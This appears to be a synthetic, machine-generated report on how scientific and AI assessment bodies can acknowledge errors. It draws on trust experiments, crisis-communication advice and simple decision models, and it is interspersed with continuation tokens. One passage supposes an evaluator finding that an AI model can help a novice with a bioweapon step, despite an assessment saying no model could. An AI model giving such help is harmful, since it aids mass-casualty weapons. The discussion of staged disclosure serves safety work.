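Publishing one's own failure to repeat a result raised perceived ability about as much as having the result confirmed, and raised perceived ethics more. When another researcher failed to repeat the result, Researcher X's ratings rose if X agreed that the original might be wrong or investigated the failure, and fell if X criticised the new study. Smaller samples of 428 students and 313 psychology researchers gave similar answers.

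These results are more encouraging than the others, because respondents at baseline had no reason to think anything was wrong, and admission still raised the ratings. But a careful researcher can get a false result by chance, and checking it again shows more diligence than most people expect. The error in the IPCC's glacier section was due to carelessness, and admitting carelessness might well lower a scientist's ratings.

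The same respondents also saw every version of what happened next, which invited them to compare a researcher who owned up with one who didn't. The survey gave Researcher X no field, employer or critics. Ebersole and colleagues acknowledge that the effects on reputation might differ if the subject already had opposing camps.

Other studies of individual scientists had broadly similar results. In *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists* (Fetterman and Sassenberg, 2015), 281 published scientists responded to scenarios and thought better of colleagues who admitted being wrong after a failed replication than of those who refused. In *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists* (Koetke, Schumann and colleagues, 2024), five studies with 2,034 participants found that describing a scientist as more aware of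 the limits of their knowledge raised trust in that scientist.

Adam Fetterman and colleagues have since tested reactions to admitted errors in five more groups of participants. University of Houston's *Common: Being Wrong. Less Common: Admitting It* reports their conclusion that admitting an error "can yield favorable perceptions". The researchers also measured trust in the scientist's field and in science as a whole, which matters to an assessment body because its mistakes may affect the reputations of thousands of researchers who had no part in them.

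### Organisations that disclose their own bad news

In law and public relations research, "stealing thunder" means revealing damaging information about yourself before somebody else does. In 1993, Kipling Williams and colleagues tested it on college students who judged mock trials. Some heard no damaging evidence, some heard it from the opposing lawyer, and others heard it first from the lawyer whose side it hurt. Disclosing the evidence first reduced its impact compared with letting the other side reveal it.

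Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen applied the idea to organisations in 2005. Participants in their experiment found an organisation more credible when it announced its own crisis than when another party did, and those who found it more credible also thought the crisis was less severe. In both studies the benefit is relative to exposure by somebody else, and a lawyer would still prefer that the jury never heard the damaging information.

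News outlets are a closer match for assessment bodies, because their main job is to publish accurate information. In *The Corrections Dilemma*, Freitag, Gochee and colleagues showed people simulated Twitter feeds in which a news organisation had published a false story about the Islamic State group. They randomly assigned each person to see a retraction from the outlet, a message from a third party questioning the story, both or neither. News Co/Lab's *The Corrections Dilemma* (2023), a summary by members of the same team, reports a sample of 2,862.

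The outlet's own retraction corrected people's beliefs better than the third party's message did. It also reduced trust in the outlet slightly, by less than it improved accuracy. Trust fell even when the outlet retracted the story before anyone else questioned it, so going first offered less protection here than research on stealing thunder would suggest.

Part of that loss may be a reaction to any correction, whoever was at fault. PsyPost's *People trust journalists less when they debunk misinformation* describes research in which journalists lost participants' trust by correcting other people's false claims. The participants had at first found the claims plausible, so they may have resented hearing that they were mistaken.

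A small loss of trust can also be reasonable. Somebody who learns that an outlet published a false story has learned something about its reliability and should trust it slightly less. If the outlet had said nothing, it would have kept that trust only because its readers didn't know about the mistake. An assessment body should want people to trust it as much as its record deserves, rather than seek the highest possible score in a poll.

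Updates also carry some risk. In *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science*, Kreps and Kriner (2020) reported five survey experiments on Covid-19 projections with more than 6,000 Americans. Playing down the uncertainty in a projection could raise short-term support for policies based on it, but a later reversal could weaken that effect or reduce trust in science. Emphasising the uncertainty from the start could also lower trust in some contexts.

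When a projection changes, the public may not distinguish an update from the correction of a factual error. The experiments therefore give an assessment body a reason to explain, when it issues an interim update, that the old statement was right given the evidence available at the time. They also suggest that an update reduces trust more when the first statement was confident.

### What the admission is compared with

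Much of the apparent conflict between these studies comes from what each one compares an admission with.

| Comparison | Study | Effect of the admission |
|---|---|---|
| Another expert raises the same flaw | Hendriks and colleagues | Seems more honest and well-meaning, but less expert |
| Another party reveals the crisis | Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen | Organisation seems more credible |
| Scientist insists there are no weaknesses | Altenmüller and colleagues | Integrity rises slightly; no clear change in expertise |
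| Scientist dismisses a failed replication | Ebersole and colleagues | Ability higher by 0.60, ethics by 0.73 |
| No failure known | Ebersole and colleagues | Ability higher by 0.26, ethics by 0.44 |
| No error known | Freitag and colleagues | Trust falls slightly; beliefs become more accurate |

The two rows from Ebersole and colleagues describe the same act, a researcher publishing their own failed replication. Its effect on perceived ability is more than twice as large when compared with dismissing the failure (0.26 + 0.34 = 0.60) as when compared with having no known failure.

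The choice of comparison doesn't fully explain why results differ. Ebersole et al. and Freitag et al. both used a baseline in which people knew of no error, but got opposite results. This is most likely because participants in Ebersole et al. judged a scientist who had conscientiously checked a result, while those in Freitag et al. judged an organisation that had told them something false.

An organisation that has found its own mistake doesn't get to choose between admission and a world without the mistake. It can admit the error, or stay silent and risk exposure. Suppose that admission costs it *a* units of trust, exposure costs *e*, and the chance of exposure is *p*. Silence then costs *pe* on average, so admission protects trust better when

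$$p > \frac{a}{e}$$

If exposure would do four times as much damage as admission, for example, the organisation should admit the error whenever the chance of exposure is above 25%. If admission raises trust, as it did for Researcher X, the organisation should always admit the error. This calculation leaves out the harm to people who rely on the false statement, and that harm is a reason to correct it even when exposure is unlikely.

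The value of *e* depends on whether people believe the critic. In the news experiment, a third party's doubts changed fewer minds than the outlet's own retraction, so an organisation might sometimes lose less trust by letting an unconvincing critic make the accusation. This was unlikely to work for the glacier error, which anyone could confirm from published sources. It would be more likely to work for an AI developer whose mistake is visible only in its internal data, such as the gap in Anthropic's biological classifiers. The wish to keep public trust therefore gives such a company a weaker incentive to disclose, which is an argument for outside audits.

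### From single scientists to an international body

Readers can treat a scientist's voluntary admission of error as evidence of character, because the scientist risks embarrassment by making it. An erratum drafted by a committee and approved by officials is much weaker evidence. An international body should therefore expect a smaller gain in perceived honesty than Dr. Romberg or Researcher X received, though appearing incompetent may hurt it just as much. It could recover some of the gain by having a named person explain the mistake.

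The audience is different too, because experimenters make sure their participants read the admission, while most people never hear about an error in a technical report. Only 29% of Americans had heard about the hacked emails after about six weeks, even though the emails were a much bigger story in the United States than the glacier error. The officials, journalists and other researchers who use the assessments are more likely to notice a correction. The best evidence about them comes from surveys by Ebersole and colleagues and by Fetterman and Sassenberg, in which scientists favoured colleagues who admitted errors. Both samples were small, and judging a colleague is different from deciding whether to base a regulation on an assessment.

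Real assessment bodies face organised opponents, which is their biggest difference from the experiments. Participants in a typical experiment read an admission once and answer questions minutes later, whereas opponents can quote it for years without the accompanying explanation. In the American survey, most conservatives who followed the email story lost trust and very few liberals did, which suggests that reactions would divide along political lines. Many of the people whom opponents reach are already suspicious and have little trust to lose. Opponents can also exploit a concealed error at least as effectively as an admitted one, so their existence is not a clear reason to stay silent.

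Criticism probably harms an organization more when it comes from people expected to support it. Kreps and Kriner found that criticism from Democratic politicians undermined trust in Covid-19 science more than criticism from Republicans did, perhaps because people expected Republicans to be critical. If this holds elsewhere, the glaciologists who exposed the 2035 date, and who still thought highly of the IPCC's work, were more damaging critics than its long-standing opponents. They were also the critics most likely to be satisfied by an early admission.

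An assessment body could test this on its own readers. It would need at least four randomly chosen groups, who would read about the same body with no error known, an error that a critic exposes, an error that the body admits first, or an error that it admits only after the critic speaks. Half of each group could then read hostile commentary and answer the same questions again a few weeks later. For a standard test with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly

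$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

Detecting a small effect of 0.1 would take about 1,600 people per group, or 6,400 in all, which is about the size of the Covid-19 study. The study would need more if some people dropped out before the second round. Recruiting that many officials would be hard, but a few hundred could still be enough to detect an effect as large as those in the replication study.

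## Arguments over how soon to acknowledge a possible error

Experiments suggest that admitting an error damages trust less than having a critic expose it. But an assessment body often has to decide what to say before it knows whether there is an error. It could say nothing until it has confirmed the mistake, issue a holding statement within days, or correct the text at once on its leaders' judgement.

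### The case for saying nothing yet

Few communication experts defend silence, but the IPCC's protocol provides for it, since officials post errata only at the end of the process. The best reason for waiting is that critics are often wrong. On 31 January 2010, eleven days after the glacier statement, the *Sunday Times* ran a story headlined "UN climate panel shamed by bogus rainforest claim". The IPCC had written that up to 40% of the Amazon forest could react drastically to slightly lower rainfall, citing a WWF report, as it had for its glacier claim.

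The sentence was correct, although it looked like a repeat of the glacier mistake. According to RealClimate (2010), the ecologist Daniel Nepstad, whose research lay behind WWF's figure, confirmed it, and the IPCC's only fault was citing WWF instead of the peer-reviewed papers. *Leakegate* (Gavin, 2010) reported that the newspaper retracted its story after 140 days. If the IPCC had conceded every plausible charge after the glacier error, it would have withdrawn a true statement about a serious risk.

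Taking back an admission also looks bad. Coombs, in *Crisis Management and Communications*, a review of research on how organisations handle crises, warns that having to correct early statements makes an organisation appear incompetent. Friedman, in *Risk Communication, the Hanford Thyroid Disease Study and Draft Reports*, argues that controversial science becomes harder to explain when an agency releases draft findings before peer review. A notice about an unconfirmed error creates the same difficulty. Lawyers may object too. The National Academies' *Improving Risk Communication* notes that liability can stop an organisation from addressing the questions people most want answered. Liability matters more to an AI developer, which people can sue, than to a UN panel.

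In *Dilemmas in Emergency Communication Policy*, a guide for public health officials, Sandman (2003) lists similar reasons that organisations give for holding back, and accepts that each is sometimes good enough. But he adds that organisations demand much stricter checks of bad news than of good news. An assessment body that would announce a flattering result after a day's checking can't easily justify spending two months checking an unflattering one.

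### The case for a holding statement

Coombs advises organisations to respond within an hour of a crisis, even if they have little new to report, because journalists will otherwise get their account from somebody else. His advice is meant for crises such as explosions and contaminated food. An error in a report rarely hurts anyone that quickly, so for an assessment body, acknowledging it within a few days is probably fast enough.

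Sandman and Lanard (2011), in *Explaining and Proclaiming Uncertainty*, argue for speaking before the facts are settled. They compare an official who waits for certainty to an engineer who has evidence that a bridge might collapse but lets people keep crossing it. In their view, officials are criticized less for an early warning that proves wrong ("darned") than for a warning that comes too late ("damned"). They would wait if one more test could settle the matter in minutes, little could go wrong in the meantime, and speaking would do irreparable harm.

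A holding statement also gives leaders an alternative to denial. In *State of Crisis Communication*, Coombs recommends denial only against false rumours, which an organisation should rebut quickly and with evidence. He advises against denial when the organisation might be at fault, because a denial that later proves false creates a second crisis. Pachauri's attack on the Indian glacier paper had roughly this effect.

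In December 2009 the IPCC could have issued a notice like this one:

> Page 493 of our 2007 report on climate impacts says that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. Glaciologists have questioned this date. We are checking where it came from and will publish what we find by 21 December. Until then, we ask readers not to rely on the date.

The IPCC could have made this statement without admitting anything it didn't know at the time. It could also have used the statement for the Amazon claim, with the sentence and dates changed, and would have had nothing to retract when the claim held up.

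The main weakness of acknowledging a possible error early is that readers may not notice the uncertainty. In April 2009, at the start of the swine flu pandemic, Richard Besser, the acting head of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, told reporters at length that his agency's advice would probably change. This is Sandman and Lanard's favourite example of such a warning, but few if any reporters covered it. A notice that the IPCC was "checking" the date in its glacier claim might have been reported as "IPCC retracts glacier claim" by evening. Sandman and Lanard therefore advise officials to repeat the uncertainty, and to say so the next day if the coverage made them sound sure.

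### The case for correcting at once

Some errors need no investigation. RealClimate pointed out that fixing the glacier passage meant deleting two sentences, and wanted the IPCC to be able to publish errata as soon as anyone identified an error. A chair who can see that two sentences contradict each other learns little from two months of review, while people go on quoting the text.

Sandman comes closest to a general defence of this policy. He advises officials to concede mistakes while events are still unfolding, because journalists will be more interested in what happens next and the mistakes will be old news later. He also reports an estimate among risk communicators that bad news does about 20 times as much damage when an organisation tries and fails to hide it as when it admits it. On that estimate, secrecy is the better choice only if it works more than 95% of the time. He cites no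 data, so this is a consultant's rule of thumb. It also covers bad news that an organisation knows to be true, so it counts against leaders who already believe a critic but say they are still checking.

Disclosing an error first may also make the wording of the response less important. Coombs describes an experiment in which the type of response made no difference to an organisation's reputation if it had disclosed the crisis itself, but mattered if someone else had. An assessment body can disclose first only when the claim of an error reaches it privately. Once a critic has published the claim, the body has lost that advantage and needs to word its response more carefully.

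According to Coombs, companies that communicate actively in a crisis suffer a sharper initial fall in share price and reputation than companies that say little, but recover faster and more strongly. An assessment body's reputation could follow the same pattern, so its leaders might be wrong to judge an admission by the first week's headlines.

This policy depends on the leaders' judgement, which is often at its worst when critics are attacking them. A chair who can correct a sentence in a day can also dismiss a sound objection that quickly, as Pachauri did.

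### A simple decision model

A small calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let *p* be the chance that the claimed error is real. If it is real, saying nothing during the investigation costs *D*, which covers both the harm to people who rely on the false statement and the trust lost by looking slow. If it isn't real, a false admission costs *F*. Without a holding statement, the expected costs are

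$$\text{say nothing yet} = pD \qquad\qquad \text{correct at once} = (1-p)F$$

Correcting at once is then better when

$$p > \frac{F}{D+F}$$

A holding statement costs *H* whether or not the claim is true, because it takes staff time and draws attention to a charge that may be baseless. In return, it reduces the cost of delay to a fraction *r* of what it would have been:

$$\text{holding statement} = H + prD$$

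Suppose, for illustration, that delay causes 10 units of harm, a false admission causes 20, a notice causes 1, and 40% of the harm from delay remains after a notice.

| Chance that the error is real | Say nothing yet | Holding statement | Correct at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 | 1.4 | 18.0 |
| 30% | 3.0 | 2.2 | 14.0 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 3.0 | 10.0 |
| 70% | 7.0 | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| 90% | 9.0 | 4.6 | 2.0 |

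With these numbers, the holding statement is the best option when *p* is between about 17% and 79%. Below that range the body should check without a public statement, and above it the body should correct the text.

RealClimate reviewed five specific charges against the IPCC's 2007 report and judged that one, or at most two, were real errors, which gives a rough estimate for *p* of 20% to 40%. A notice is best in that range, though five charges are a tiny sample and the reviewers were climate scientists defending their field. Officials should also adjust *p* for each claim. For example, Cogley's evidence about the glaciers was easy to confirm from published sources, so *p* was close to 100% for anyone who checked.

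### Assumptions that change the answer

The holding statement is the best choice in the middle of the table partly because, in this example, it does little harm and is fairly effective. If a notice did more than 4 units of harm instead of 1, it would not be the best choice at any value of *p*. The harm could be that great when opponents are waiting for something to quote, as they were just before the Copenhagen summit.

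A notice is also pointless if the people relying on the figure never see it. Suppose it prevents only 5% of the harm from delay instead of 60%. It then prevents at most half a unit of harm and causes a whole unit, so saying nothing is always better. Research on medical retractions suggests this is a realistic worry. A body that posts a notice on its website without writing to known users may get all the bad publicity and little of the benefit.

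The speed of the investigation matters as much. If officials can settle the question in a day, so that delay does 1 unit of harm instead of 10, the notice again does more harm than it prevents. This is consistent with Sandman and Lanard's exception for a test that takes minutes. But officials tend to underestimate how long checking will take, so they could set a limit of a few days and issue the notice if they haven't finished by then.

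Correcting at once looks best at 90% only under the model's assumption that the new text will be right. The IPCC could have been certain that 2035 was wrong and still made another error by replacing it with 2350. If there is a 30% chance that the new text is also false, and that error causes the same loss as a false admission, correcting at once has an expected loss of 7.4 units at 90%, compared with 4.6 for a notice. Leaders who know that a sentence is wrong but don't know the right replacement can avoid this problem by simply withdrawing it.

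### Floods of hostile claims

One objection to publishing a notice for every complaint is that opponents will overwhelm the assessment body with complaints. According to RealClimate, after the glacier story broke, critics searched the IPCC's volumes for more embarrassing mistakes, and newspapers gave the results names like "Africagate".

PBL received about 40 claims through its website in 2010, a manageable number, and later recommended that the IPCC open a permanent site of its own. But PBL's site was in Dutch and invited claims from experts in one country. A body that accepts claims in English from anyone could receive far more, particularly now that AI can write a plausible complaint with references in seconds.

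In the model, the more harm a delay would do, the smaller the chance of a real error needed to justify a notice. With the other numbers unchanged, a notice is justified when *p* is above about 3% if delay would do 50 units of harm, but never if it would do only 1 unit. Officials could reserve notices for claims that would change a main conclusion, a risk rating or advice that people are acting on. Other claims could go into a public log much like the record Chris Field proposed for the IPCC, except that each claim would be entered on the day it arrives.

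A log gives hostile claims some publicity, but one entry among dozens makes a weak news story, and a critic with a long list of rejected claims becomes easier to ignore. The log also protects honest critics, who could use it to show when they raised a problem.

### Early statements that turn out to be wrong

During an outbreak of food poisoning that killed 50 people, a public health institute in Hamburg announced on 26 May 2011 that it had found *E. coli* on Spanish cucumbers, which it wrongly identified as the probable source. Sandman and Lanard blame the institute's overconfidence, and criticise other authorities for leaving the claim uncorrected for five days.

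Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment replied to Sandman and Lanard that it had posted an opinion on its website the same day, which noted that no evidence yet linked the outbreak to the cucumbers. They acknowledged this but pointed out that the major media and officials across Europe had missed the opinion, and that no agency outside Spain had put out a press release disagreeing with Hamburg.

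The institute could have announced that it had found contaminated cucumbers and said that the source of the outbreak was still unknown. An admission of error can likewise be limited to what is already known. On the Amazon sentence, the IPCC could have conceded within a day that it had cited the wrong kind of source and said that it was still checking the science. Both statements would still have been correct after the investigation.

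### Authors and governments

Authors are likely to resist a notice about their own work. Martin Parry had co-chaired the volume containing the glacier claim. Seven weeks after the IPCC's statement, he still described the claim's source as "apparently reliable" in responses published by Klimazwiebel (2010). He faulted the text only for expressing too much confidence. When PBL's reviewers reported further mistakes that July, the authors accepted only a few, according to Wild Singapore News (2010), and Parry called the errors "near-trivial".

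Authors aren't always wrong to resist. In his list, Parry also defended a passage on the cost of natural disasters, and RealClimate agreed that the dispute was a difference of opinion. So someone other than the authors should decide, after hearing from them.

The *Sunday Times* case shows how an outside arbiter can help. According to CJR, the newspaper did nothing about its Amazon story until Simon Lewis, a forest scientist whose views it had misrepresented, complained to the Press Complaints Commission, then the British press's complaints body. The correction followed about three months later, without a formal ruling. Richard North, the blogger whose research lay behind the original story, then complained that the correction was misleading. The commission rejected his complaint in *Dr Richard A E North v The Sunday Times*, so having an arbiter also gave the newspaper some protection.

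Three months is much too long to wait for a holding statement. An assessment body could let one person who did not work on the report issue notices of possible errors, but not change the report's text. Authors would have a day or two to point out mistakes in the notice, and experts would still decide whether the disputed sentence was wrong.

Governments must approve any erratum to an IPCC summary unless they delegate the decision. A holding statement should be easier to delegate, since it changes no approved wording. Coombs recommends drafting crisis messages and having lawyers approve them before a crisis, with blanks for the facts. Governments could approve a holding statement in the same way, with blanks for the disputed sentence, the objection and the date of the next announcement. Sandman's reason for preparing early is that senior people who haven't thought about a candour policy beforehand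 will overrule it during a crisis.

### Warning people before correcting the text

Suppose an AI assessment states that no available model can help a novice with a certain step in making a biological weapon, and an evaluator then reports that one can. The companies and laboratories that could tighten their checks need to know immediately, before a committee agrees on new wording.

Sandman argues that an official who has overestimated a risk is harmed fairly little, while one who must announce that "it's worse than we thought" loses much credibility the first time and all of it the second. If so, the losses in the model depend on whether the alleged error overstated or understated the risk. The numbers below are again only illustrations, and the loss from issuing a notice and the notice's effect are unchanged.

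| Claim | Cost of delay | Cost of acting on a false claim | Issue a notice above | Act at once above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The report understates a danger | 50 | 3 | 3% | 9% |
| The report overstates a danger | 5 | 50 | 33% | 94% |

Acting at once means issuing a warning in the first row and lowering the risk estimate in the second. A body might therefore warn people on evidence far too weak to justify reassuring them.

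This argument can go too far. A body that issued a warning whenever *p* reached 9% would be wrong about ten times out of eleven, and each false alarm would make the next one more damaging. Sandman was also writing about emergencies, when people are already frightened and listening. Early warnings should probably be rare and limited to severe harms. They should also tell people what to do, since Coombs puts instructions that help people protect themselves ahead of reputation. For example, "Screen these orders more strictly until we report on 1 March" is more useful than "our assessment may contain an error".

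### Corrections that contain dangerous details

A full correction of the same sentence would explain which model helped, which step it helped with, and how the evaluator got it to help. These details could teach someone to repeat it. Researchers who find software flaws have the same problem and have developed a way to disclose them in stages.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, sends the full technical details of a flaw to the company responsible and gives it 90 days to release a fix (Google Project Zero, 2019). If the fix comes out in time, the team publishes the details 30 days later. If not, it publishes them at the deadline.

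Since July 2025 the team has also publicly announced its reports of flaws within about a week of making them. Willis (2025), who announced the change, explains that many flaws are in components such as chips, whose makers may have a fix long before the companies that use the components pass it on. Those companies know from the early notice to expect a fix. An error in an assessment spreads in much the same way to work that cites it, so an evaluator that announced a possible mistake early would give everyone citing the affected figure a reason to watch for a correction.

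Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2025), a public tracker, lists only who received each report, the product, the date and the deadline. One entry is for a flaw in Apple's software that the team reported on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. Willis calls such a notice "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers", though he concedes that it will bring unwelcome attention to some companies. In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier reports "mixed feelings" about the change.

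An assessment body could follow a similar sequence. Within a week, it would announce which document was under review, whether the possible error understated or overstated the danger, and when it would report. It would give the details privately to the governments and developers able to act on them. Later it would publish the corrected conclusion, and the method only if that had become safe.

The comparison with software fails at the last stage. Details of a software flaw do little harm once most people have installed a fix, but nobody can patch human biology, so some details should never be made public, and an automatic deadline for releasing them would be dangerous. Even the first notice could reveal too much if it named a particular pathogen, whereas Willis can reasonably assume that nobody is surprised to learn of another software flaw.

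Without a deadline, however, a developer could withhold any embarrassing fact by calling it dangerous. Sandman suggests that organisations log every decision to be less than candid, including the reasons and any dissent, so that others can judge those decisions later. An independent reviewer with security clearance could read the log and say publicly whether the secrecy protected people or only the developer's reputation.

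### What a candid acknowledgement contains

Once the body has confirmed an error, its notice should quote the wrong statement and give its page number, so that people can search for the words and find out whether they have repeated them. Euphemisms prevent this even when they are true. During the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, the plant's owner announced that the reactor was "cooling according to design". Its public relations director later explained to Sandman that engineers design reactors to cool even after serious mistakes, and Sandman thinks the phrase permanently damaged the company's credibility. The IPCC's reference to "poorly substantiated estimates" was much less misleading, but it also omitted the false claim.

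The notice should then give the correct statement, or make clear that nobody knows it. Next, it should include how the mistake happened, so that readers can judge whether others are likely. A typing error affects one number, but an unchecked source or faulty code may have affected many. If the body hasn't yet looked for related errors, it should say so.

The notice should also explain what the error does not affect, so that people don't discard sound conclusions along with the bad sentence. This explanation is the easiest part to abuse. Parry said he wanted the world to take from PBL's review that the errors did not undermine the IPCC's conclusions. He was right about the conclusions, but a notice that opens this way sounds like an excuse. Sandman's solution is to put the reassuring fact in a subordinate clause and the admission in the main one, as in "Although our findings on water supply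 still stand, we published a date that no study supported."

In his account, an apology expresses regret that the error happened, sympathy for the people it affected, and some responsibility for it. If lawyers forbid accepting responsibility, he would still express regret and sympathy. He also warns against moving on too quickly to the lessons learned. A promise of reform improved a scientist's reputation in experiments, so the notice should include one after the admission.
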